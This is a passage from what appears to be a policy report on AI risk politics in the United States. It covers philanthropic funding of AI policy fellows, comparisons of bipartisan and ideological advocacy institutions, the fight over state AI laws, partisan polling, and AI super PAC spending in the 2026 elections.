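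None of these experiments tested how conservatives judge a conservative group after learning that a liberal foundation supports it. The donors in the Erickson ad were invented people and companies with no known politics. A Republican staff member might react much more strongly to Soros's name, or might not care about the funding if the group's director had worked for Reagan.

### The dispute over Horizon fellows

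Open Philanthropy's funding of AI policy staff became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senator Martin Heinrich each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

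Some critics objected to the ideas they thought the fellows would bring. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias. She also thought it would lead to licensing rules that protected the largest AI companies.

Others objected to the arrangement. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. That rule would bar ClearPath's fellows from working on energy in the Republican offices that host them.

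Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Seeking applicants who are interested in a subject is different from requiring them to reach a conclusion about it, but critics had some reason to doubt the distinction.

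Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. That deals with the suspicion that he wanted to make money from AI rules, but Raji objected to his influence on what the rules would be.

Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently, but he didn't answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Later tax filings show only some of the sources. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon, including $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Nearly $18 million came through organizations that manage donor-advised funds. These organizations don't have to identify the original donors, so some of that money may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

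Conservatives soon took up the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation described the organization in Politico's report as "left-wing billionaire-backed." The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected the fellows to effective altruists' support for limits on chip exports to China. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suited it. Raji had made a similar complaint from the left two years earlier. Critics on the left and right can use the same facts about Horizon because the donor is both a billionaire with AI investments and a supporter of liberal causes.

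They can also connect grants that have little to do with each other. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* noted that The Argument, a center-left publication, had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for journalism about economic growth, and then listed the publication's articles critical of AI companies.

The funder has since become much larger. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, including its work on global health and animal welfare. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he said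 Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

Berger also said that regulators could later hire people from the AI safety groups that philanthropy supports. Training future officials is a normal aim for a policy funder, and ClearPath does it too, but critics of Horizon object to it. The critics may soon have a stronger argument. Smith expects Coefficient to become one of the main channels for donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees if the company goes public. Berger insists that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but much of the money for AI safety advocacy could then come from people who made their fortunes at an AI company.

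### Disclosure, pooled funds and unrestricted grants

Publishing donors' names is the easiest remedy. The Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector* argues that the long-term benefits far outweigh the short-term embarrassment. Responsible Statecraft (2022), the institute's magazine, reported a poll in which the public expected think tanks to disclose their donors. But it noted that the Heritage Foundation, perhaps the most influential think tank on the right, doesn't do so, which suggests that a group conservatives already trust can manage without disclosure. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure* adds that legislatures and courts have never seriously examined whether disclosure laws inform voters.

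Conservative grantees may also have more to lose from disclosure now that the White House has attacked large foundations, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *100 Plus Foundations Stand United as White House Goes on the Attack* describes. Still, an AI policy group that takes Coefficient's money can't count on keeping it secret. One critic complained in the Politico article that the network was "all kind of hidden", and a published list of grants with amounts would have answered him. Open Philanthropy's page on Nolan's center is a good model because it stated the funder's disagreements with the grantee before anyone else could expose them.

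Pooled funds, in which several donors give through one organization, would make a grantee less dependent on any one donor, but only if no donor supplies most of the money. The biodefense commission has had more than a dozen donors, but one has given at least $17.6 million. A pool that hides its donors can also make suspicion worse, as the unidentified money behind Horizon does. To satisfy conservatives, a pool would need some donors they recognize as their own, with a real say in who gets the grants.

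Unrestricted grants let an organization choose its own projects, which weakens the charge that a donor dictated its positions. Arnold, Hewlett and Mott all gave ClearPath general support. But the donor still chooses whom to support. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large research organization, more than $15 million to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Politico still treated this funding as evidence of influence, because Matheny was prominent in effective altruism. Short grants can also create pressure, even without conditions, because an organization that needs a renewal every year has a reason to please its donor. Hewlett's 2025 grant to ClearPath lasted 12 months. ClearPath could survive losing such a grant because it has Faison's money, but a new group might not.

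Donors from an advocate's own side offer the best protection, especially if they give first. Because Dunn had already paid for Levin's post, Pew and the Public Welfare Foundation were helping an existing conservative project grow. Open Philanthropy could likewise pay for Nolan's assistant without seeming to have created Nolan's advocacy. AI policy is a younger field with few established conservative advocates, so an outside funder would often have to help create the organizations it wanted to support. That would repeat the part of Horizon's origins that critics found easiest to attack.

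## Is it better to work inside an ideological institution or to found a bipartisan one?

The choice depends mainly on whether one of the parties has a reason to oppose the policy. If one does, an advocate inside an ideological institution can protect a politician who supports the policy from accusations of disloyalty, which a bipartisan body can rarely do. Otherwise, a bipartisan body can work with whoever wins the next election. The prison reformers had both kinds of help, from Right on Crime and from nonpartisan analysts.

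### The case for an ideological home

A new advocate at an established institution benefits from its reputation and contacts. In early 2011 Darcy Scott Martin, a progressive lobbyist, took Christopher Preble of the libertarian Cato Institute to meet Mick Mulvaney, a new Republican congressman. She expected Preble would have to introduce Mulvaney to libertarian arguments for cutting military spending, but Cato's publications were already all over his office, according to *The Sequester, the Pentagon, and the Little Campaign That Could* (Bennett, 2015). A new bipartisan group would have needed years to build that kind of reputation.

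Colleagues at such an institution also have a reason to defend an advocate whom other conservatives attack, because the attack reflects on them too. The advocate avoids the bipartisan compromises that Grover Norquist, quoted in Polimedio's *How Conservatives and Progressives Will Work Together Next Year*, equates with gridlock.

An ideological institution's beliefs limit what its staff can say. Right on Crime's founding statement left out race, and an analyst at a free-market think tank who came to support a carbon tax would probably have to argue for it elsewhere. The institution's priorities can also change. Right on Crime endorsed stricter bail as its party returned to law-and-order politics.

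### The case for a bipartisan body

Many issues don't belong to either party. In a 2019 essay for the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank, Brink Lindsey listed many of them, including zoning, Medicare's payment rules and occupational licensing. He argued that people working on these issues can build alliances across parties without anyone accusing them of selling out. If he is right, putting a new issue in a conservative or liberal institution could create the partisan division its advocates fear.

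A body with members from both parties also has a member who can contact the winning party after any election. The biodefense commission, for example, has kept working through three changes of president.

But few voters or donors think of themselves as bipartisan the way others think of themselves as conservative, so a body like this has no faction that will fight for it. This weakness has never really been tested at the commission, because hardly anyone campaigns against biodefense, but it did hurt the supporters of the Common Core school standards when they faced opposition.

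Hurlburt and Polimedio's 2016 comparison for New America is the closest thing to a test of these arguments. It covers Common Core, prison reform, the evangelical climate campaign and an effort to cut the Pentagon's budget. It draws on researchers' histories of each case and interviews with more than a dozen people who had built such coalitions.

### The Pentagon budget campaign

In February 2010, Preble and a liberal co-author published an article calling for large defense cuts. It inspired Barney Frank, a liberal Democrat in the House, to set up a task force with three other members of Congress, including the libertarian Republican Ron Paul. The task force's experts came from Cato, the liberal Center for American Progress and several smaller groups. They proposed nearly $1 trillion in cuts over ten years and briefed the staff of a presidential debt commission. That December, the commission's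 chairmen recommended cuts of about the same size.

By then the Tea Party had helped Republicans win the House. More than a third of House Republicans claimed a connection with it, and many of them wanted to cut every kind of spending, including defense. In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which would impose automatic cuts unless the parties agreed on an alternative, and they failed to agree. The Congressional Budget Office had projected that the cuts would total $1.1 trillion over ten years, including $492 billion from the Pentagon.

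The left-right alliance became a formal campaign around this time. In January 2012 its members held a secret retreat on an island off Georgia, and at least one participant arrived fearing fistfights. They agreed to campaign only on the total size of the defense budget. Each group could keep its own opinion about which weapons to cut and what to do with the savings.

In Washington, the organizers met regularly with about 20 House aides from the far ends of both parties to count votes and plan amendments. They could persuade the office of Barbara Lee, a liberal Democrat, to let Justin Amash, a Tea Party Republican, take the lead on an amendment. Cato's approval made the cuts look safe to conservatives, and the Center for American Progress did the same for liberals. The central campaign never had more than $500,000 a year. The conservative partners accepted that the money came from progressive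 foundations, but they preferred not to be publicly linked to the steering committee.

Pentagon spending fell by 17 percent, from $691.3 billion in 2010 to $574.2 billion in 2014. Bennett acknowledges that the coalition was not directly responsible. Party leaders and the White House had largely written the 2011 law, five months before the retreat, and American troops were leaving Iraq. He also writes that, based on what happened after earlier wars, spending could be expected to fall by 3 to 4 percent a year. That comes to 11 to 15 percent over four years, so only about 2 to 6 points of the decline were unusual. The Tea Party might have produced those without help from the left. The coalition probably did more to keep the cuts in place than to cause them.

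The cuts didn't last. In 2014, as the Islamic State (ISIS) gained strength and Russia invaded Ukraine, security became an election issue again. The next spring, Republican leaders in Congress added $38 billion to a war account that the 2011 limits did not cover. Congress also raised the limits themselves for every year from 2014 through 2019, according to Lynch of the Congressional Research Service.

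The Trump administration has asked for $1.5 trillion for the Pentagon for 2027. Rainey (2026), in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*, reports that officials now expect about $1.1 trillion, still nearly twice the 2014 figure without adjusting for inflation. Some House Republicans are again reluctant to give the military more money. But when the House passed its annual defense bill in July by 216 to 212, members voted mostly by party, and Democrats objected to the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

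The personal relationships may have outlasted the savings. Participants told Bennett that they had since worked together on Syria, surveillance and prison reform.

### Common Core's missing defenders

Common Core set out what students should know in math and English at each grade. The National Governors Association and the Council of Chief State School Officers, two associations of state officials, commissioned the standards, and about 45 states adopted them in 2010. McGuinn and Supovitz (2016), in *Parallel Play in the Education Sandbox*, explain that supporters presented the standards as common sense from experts and hoped this would keep politics out. When awarding education grants, the Obama administration favored states that adopted the standards.

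For about two years hardly anyone objected to the Common Core standards, and supporters took the silence for approval. Then Tea Party groups and broadcasters such as Glenn Beck attacked "Obamacore" as a federal takeover of schools. Opponents on the left organized a little later. Many teachers did not want states to judge them by their students' test scores, and other critics distrusted the large companies that backed the standards.

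Nobody was responsible for defending the standards. The two associations had small staffs and little experience of public campaigns. National groups and state agencies each expected the other to make the case. Many of the governors who had adopted the standards had left office, and one who remained, Bobby Jindal of Louisiana, turned against the standards.

Education Next's *Partisanship and Public Opinion on the Common Core* reports that Republican support for the standards fell from 57 percent in 2013 to 43 percent in 2014, while Democratic support barely moved. In a 2015 Louisiana survey, some people heard a question that named Common Core and others heard the same question without the name. Only 22 percent of Republicans supported the standards with the name, but 71 percent did without it, almost the same as among Democrats. Most Republicans there evidently did not object to common standards,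 but disliked a program they associated with Obama, or at least its name.

Yet the Common Core standards mostly survived. Indiana was the first state to repeal them, but its law required officials to use them as the base for the replacement. Erin Tuttle, a co-founder of the repeal campaign, complained that "Indiana still has Common Core." The Republican governor, Mike Pence, and the Democratic school superintendent, Glenda Ritz, had worked together on repeal but immediately resumed fighting over other issues.

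By 2017 only eight states had moved to repeal the Common Core standards (Education Week, *Despite Controversy, Most States Continue to Use Common Core*, 2017). Dozens still used the math standards eight years later, some under new names (Piedmont Exedra, *Some 15 years after disastrous debut, Common Core Math endures in many states*, 2025). States had already paid for training and new materials, and opponents had never agreed on a replacement. So the bipartisan approach lost Republican voters within a few years but still left most states with a policy that was expensive to undo.

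### When do outsider coalitions work?

Hurlburt and Polimedio found that transpartisan coalitions did better when they had:

- a recent shift within a party or between the parties, such as the Republican takeover of Texas;
- an issue that neither party needed to hold its own supporters together;
- a proposal that fit beliefs both sides already held, usually about personal liberty, shared moral values or saving money;
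- activists and popular support outside Washington;
- enough time and money to build trust.

Prison reform had all of these. The Pentagon campaign had the Tea Party's arrival and an argument about saving money, but little support of its own outside Washington. After 2014, both parties also cared too much about security to stay out of the issue.

They also concluded that these coalitions had more power to disrupt policies than to construct new ones. People can oppose a policy for different reasons, but they have to agree on details to replace it. Common Core's conservative opponents wanted a smaller federal role in education and private school vouchers, while its progressive opponents wanted more education spending and no vouchers. The Pentagon campaign stayed united by discussing only the total, so it had no shared view on what to cut. The automatic cuts then fell across the board, which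 frustrated defense experts.

This is plausible, but four hand-picked cases can't establish it. Only prison reform produced broad new policy, so anything unusual about prison reform can look like a cause of success. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one for every kind of coalition in American politics, because opponents need to win in only one chamber. And McGuinn and Supovitz found little direct contact between the left and right wings of Common Core's opposition, so it was barely a coalition.

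New America was not a neutral observer either. Heather Hurlburt, who led the project, was the liberal co-author of the 2010 article that inspired Frank's task force. Steven Teles, who co-wrote two of the case studies, helped steer the project.

### The institutions side by side

New America compared coalitions, not institutions, and its cases don't include a standing bipartisan body like the biodefense commission. Adding the organizations that work on clean energy, carbon taxes and biodefense gives a wider comparison:

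| Organization or project | Host | Messengers | Issue | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on Crime | Conservative think tank in Texas | Well-known conservatives | Prison reform | Helped spread state reforms and pass the First Step Act | Active since 2010, with a tougher line on bail |
| Evangelical Climate Initiative | Evangelical environmental group | Pastors and college presidents | Carbon limits | No federal limit | The host moved on to pollution and unborn children |
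| ClearPath | Independent, conservative | Republican energy advocates | Clean-energy technology | Congress kept most of the tax credits it favored | Active since 2014 on its founder's money |
| Climate Leadership Council | Independent, with Republican founders | Former officials, economists and companies | Carbon tax | Almost no Republican votes | Active, but now works largely on trade and energy supply |
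| Biodefense commission | Conservative think tank, then a centrist one | Former officials of both parties | Biodefense planning | A national strategy, poorly carried out | Active since 2014 |
| Pentagon Budget Campaign | Small office between existing groups | Cato and the Center for American Progress | Total defense spending | Helped protect the 2011 cuts | Congress began to reverse the cuts within a few years |
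| Common Core | Two associations of state officials | Education experts and officials | School standards | About 45 states adopted them | Lost most Republican voters, but most states kept the content |

The policy each group wanted explains these results better than the type of institution does. ClearPath and the Climate Leadership Council are both independent, but only the Council wanted a carbon tax. The evangelical campaign worked within an ideological community and still failed.

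An organization can also long outlast its influence. The Council still publishes papers nine years after its plan appeared because its donors still fund them. The table probably makes both types look more durable than they are, since it leaves out groups that closed before anyone studied them.

### Choosing a form for the task

An ideological institution suits advocates who need to change a party's position or keep its votes when a policy is under attack. It is also better for training people for congressional offices, which mostly hire from their own side. A bipartisan institution is better for work that both parties can use, such as forecasting prison populations or checking every year whether agencies have followed a strategy.

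Advocates can also use both kinds of institution, one after the other. When a party distrusts a policy, work inside the ideological institution should come first, because few of the party's politicians will ask a neutral expert for help with something they are afraid to support. Prison reform roughly followed this order outside Texas, but in Texas both kinds of work happened at the same time.

When neither party has taken a side, a bipartisan group can start the work, but it should find defenders in ideological institutions on both sides before the policy reaches ordinary people. Common Core's supporters had two quiet years to do this and more than $200 million from the Gates Foundation, much of which went to groups working to get the standards adopted. McGuinn and Supovitz cite another remedy from the education scholar Frederick Hess, who thought supporters should have started in a few enthusiastic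 states and let others copy the results. Prison reform spread from Texas in much the same way.

The Pentagon campaign combined the two approaches more simply. Cato and the Center for American Progress kept their own names and arguments, and a small office arranged meetings between them. That was enough to defend a single budget figure, but a law that agencies must carry out for years would need people who can agree on much more.

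## Could AI risk become a party issue as climate change did?

AI risk could still become a party issue, although it had not clearly become one by December 2026. Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and some of Donald Trump's best-known supporters want the government to test the most powerful systems before companies release them. But action on climate change once had prominent supporters in both parties too, and some of the pressures that divided the parties over it now apply to AI.

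### How climate opinion divided

Gallup has asked Americans since the late 1990s whether the effects of global warming have already begun. At first, roughly half of each party said yes. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats did, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. In 2021 the figures were about 82 percent and 29 percent. The gap grew because Democrats became more convinced and Republicans more doubtful, with the larger shift among Democrats.

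Some Republican leaders once supported action on climate change. George H. W. Bush promised in 1988 to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and John McCain ran for president in 2008 on a cap-and-trade plan. That year Newt Gingrich appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, in a television advertisement calling for climate action, though he later called the appearance a mistake.

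In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The vote showed only what senators would all reject, because some wanted a better treaty and others wanted none.

Conservative think tanks organized much of the opposition. In *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap describe how these groups publicized doubts about climate science in the 1990s. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, scientists who shared the doubts testified more often. *The Organisation of Denial* (2008), by Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman, found that more than 90 percent of 141 books that played down environmental problems had links to conservative think tanks.

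News coverage made doubts about human-caused warming look more common among scientists than they were. Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) studied articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that warming is natural.

Party cues probably affected public concern about climate change more than the science or the weather did. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that concern mostly followed what politicians said and how the economy was doing. Media coverage also had an effect, but it largely followed what politicians said. Extreme weather had no effect on overall opinion.

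Voters can respond to cues from the opposing party as well as their own. Merkley and Stecula found in *Party Cues in the News* that climate coverage carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican voters seem to have moved away from the position they heard Democrats take. Al Gore, the Democratic vice president who became the best-known climate campaigner, may have won many Democrats to the cause but put off some Republicans. Prominent Democratic support for AI rules could likewise turn Republican voters against those rules, even if no Republican leader told them to oppose them.

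### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to President Trump's main budget bill. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that few people noticed the ban until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing about the ban and would otherwise have voted no.

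The opponents, who had little else in common, included the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a law protecting children that Texas had just passed, and its legislature was not due to meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders that they supported Trump's bill and American dominance in AI, but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens.

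Republicans could have passed the ban without any Democratic votes, but Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Ted Cruz, the ban's main defender in the Senate, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of law. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing the ban altogether, and early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

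This vote overstates the agreement, much as the 1997 climate vote did. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there."

The argument over state laws has continued since then:

- In November 2025 Republican lawmakers looked for another way to block states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
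- In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money.
- In May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies agreed to let the government review their most advanced models for national security risks before release.
- On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

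The bipartisan June draft offered each side something but drew criticism from several groups. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

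By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but expected no quick result. By early December, Congress had still not passed a general law on advanced AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto the bills they pass.

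### Republicans against Republicans, and Democrats with different priorities

Populist Republicans such as Bannon, Hawley and Greene distrust large technology companies and fear for workers' jobs. Many religious conservatives share their position for different reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that they believe God made people in his image and nothing else should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, calls building a machine that would supersede people one of the "most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake.

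Other religious conservatives are more hopeful about the technology. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, as long as it did so responsibly.

Technology-aligned Republicans want light regulation and a single national standard. They include Cruz, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI. Trump has mostly sided with them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even after leaders of some AI companies had called for a slowdown, he opposed one because China might gain an advantage.

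Democrats mostly favor regulation but disagree about its purpose. Unions care most about jobs, and others about bias, children's safety, electricity bills or the environment. A smaller group focuses on severe risks, including Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's law on advanced AI. Some on the left consider talk of catastrophe a distraction, as Deborah Raji did when she criticized the Horizon fellows. These priorities compete for space in a bill, but Democrats have not yet had to choose between allies.

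Conservative media are also divided over AI. Conservative talk radio hosts rarely defended carbon limits in 2009, but Bannon's podcast regularly carries warnings about AI. The Washington Examiner has reported both on conservatives who want mandatory testing and on the billionaire money behind AI policy fellowships. This division helps keep the issue from becoming a loyalty test, as long as Bannon and others are willing to disagree with Trump about it.

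### Advocates and their letters

Three advocacy groups have tried to keep support in both parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and the AI Policy Network lobby for safeguards and describe themselves as bipartisan. The Alliance for Secure AI also argues for caution. Its chief executive, Steinhauser, is a conservative campaign strategist who once worked for FreedomWorks, which later campaigned for the First Step Act. This background makes him better placed than most AI researchers to vouch for regulation to conservatives.

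The clearest attempt at vouching came in May 2026, when more than 60 people aligned with Trump, including Bannon, signed a letter asking him to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before release. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that a conservative group called Humans First organized the letter. The signers cited the dangers of help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets, and compared the rules they wanted with those for nuclear materials and aircraft.

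The letter went much further than Right on Crime's founding statement, which committed its signers to no particular policy. The signers also addressed it to a president who could act on it and presented testing as an "America First" policy. But signatures show only that organizers can bring people together, as the evangelical climate campaign found. Bannon's campaign against the 2025 ban is better evidence that some of these signers will fight, although they were trying to block a policy then and now want to create one.

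### What voters of each party say

The newest detailed figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In the poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too quickly", compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken the same month, found a similar gap, with 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

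These gaps of 22 and 24 points are larger than the climate gap of the late 1990s and about two-thirds as large as the climate gap of 2008. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but voters in the two parties differ a good deal in how worried they are about AI, which rules out the common claim that they feel the same about it.

****Democrats and Republicans differ little on other questions. Labow found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults called human control extremely or very important. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. Urwin, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, cites an earlier Pew survey in which nearly the same share of each party was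 more concerned than excited about AI.

Question wording clearly affects survey results, but it doesn't account for the general unease about AI. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and in all of them more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's latest survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

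Neither party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI yet. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust Republicans more and 39 percent trust neither. But Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent disapprove of how Trump has handled AI. Some Republicans may report less worry about AI because their party is in charge. If so, the partisan gap in worry could shrink under a Democratic president. Polls from a single month can't show whether that gap is growing.

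### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections, and each had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

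Public First wants stronger safeguards. Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million, according to Urwin. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of its money in elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. These were some of the closest or most expensive contests:

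| Contest | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with an allied group | None reported | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
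| Florida's 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | About $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D) |

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the New York race didn't produce an opponent of regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andrews attacked her opponent in that state as "Data Center Darline". Voters across the country also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day.

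Both networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

None of this proves that voters punished candidates for their views on AI. Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, and most Republicans in close races lost, whichever network supported them. But according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centers helped Democrats win. If Democratic politicians agree, they will campaign against AI companies more often, and Republican voters will hear the case for regulation more often from Democrats.

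### Does the warning about regulation apply?

Dagan and Teles doubted that the prison reformers' method would work for causes that need more regulation. They wrote that for such issues "single-party coalitions are the only way forward", and gave Obama's health care law and global warming as examples.

The defeat of the ban on state laws fits Dagan and Teles's warning. The ban's opponents wanted to keep regulations, but Republican governors could describe the fight as one against federal power, the kind of cause they thought suited the method. The defeat also fits Hurlburt and Polimedio's finding that coalitions of left and right are better at stopping a policy than at building one.

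There are some counterexamples. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them. It had wide support in both parties, and Melania Trump endorsed it. Republican legislators in Texas passed AI rules to protect children. These laws add regulation, so the warning is too broad as Dagan and Teles stated it in 2015, before populists comfortable with regulating large companies had much influence in the Republican Party.

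But politicians find it hard to defend fake sexual images of teenagers, and the law placed little burden on AI developers. A law that could delay the release of a powerful model would burden them far more, and opponents could cite China as a reason to reject it. Congress has passed no law of that kind, so the warning has not yet had a real test on the policies that matter most for severe risk.

### Are AI companies becoming an anchor group?

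AI companies and their investors have the money of an anchor group but few voters of their own, and most of the Republicans they supported in 2026 lost. Oil and coal companies had the support of workers, suppliers and states whose economies depended on them. Data centers could eventually give local builders, landowners and power companies a similar stake in AI, but so far many communities have organized against the data centers.

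The companies also disagree with each other. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive paid for opposing campaigns, and both networks supported candidates in each party. An anchor group normally belongs to one party and mostly agrees on its main interest. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended the election with just over $20 million. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

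For now, AI companies look more like important donors with access to the president than like an anchor group. That access may be enough to protect them. Trump made the First Step Act safer for Republicans to support, and he could likewise make it dangerous for them to vote for AI testing. The companies would then have much of an anchor group's protection without having to win over Republican voters, but that protection would depend on Trump, who is in his last term.

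### Distrust of companies and fear of catastrophe

People can share anger at AI companies without agreeing about preventing severe harm. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI divides the concerns she hears into immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen a teenager's mental health crisis, and long-term or existential threats. The immediate harms have driven most state AI laws. A person can feel strongly about the immediate harms and have no opinion on whether an AI system might escape human control.

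Some critics of the AI industry reject the fear of catastrophe. The investor Roger McNamee, a harsh critic, told Woolf that companies began talking about catastrophe to make their products seem revolutionary. He sees no way for such software to threaten humanity, except by putting so many people out of work that they revolt. A vote against a data center may likewise reflect worry about electricity bills, water or noise, and blocking one building doesn't make a model safer.

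There is some agreement on severe harm. The Humans First letter names biological weapons, and large majorities in a poll want AI to stay under human control. Engagious's focus groups also supported government testing. But "human control" is easy to endorse, and the poll did not measure what people would give up for it. A better test would be whether Republicans and Democrats would accept a delay in American models for testing, even if China did not delay its own.

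A coalition built on distrust alone could also turn against safety work. Anthropic pays for much of the campaign for safeguards, and critics on the right and left already accuse the company of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors.

### Signs that polarization has begun

Climate change suggests several things to watch for, most of them visible before an issue becomes a firm part of party identity:

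- **A widening gap on the same question.** If the 54 percent of Republicans who say AI is developing too fast fell below 40 percent while the Democratic figure held or rose, the parties would be separating as they did on climate.
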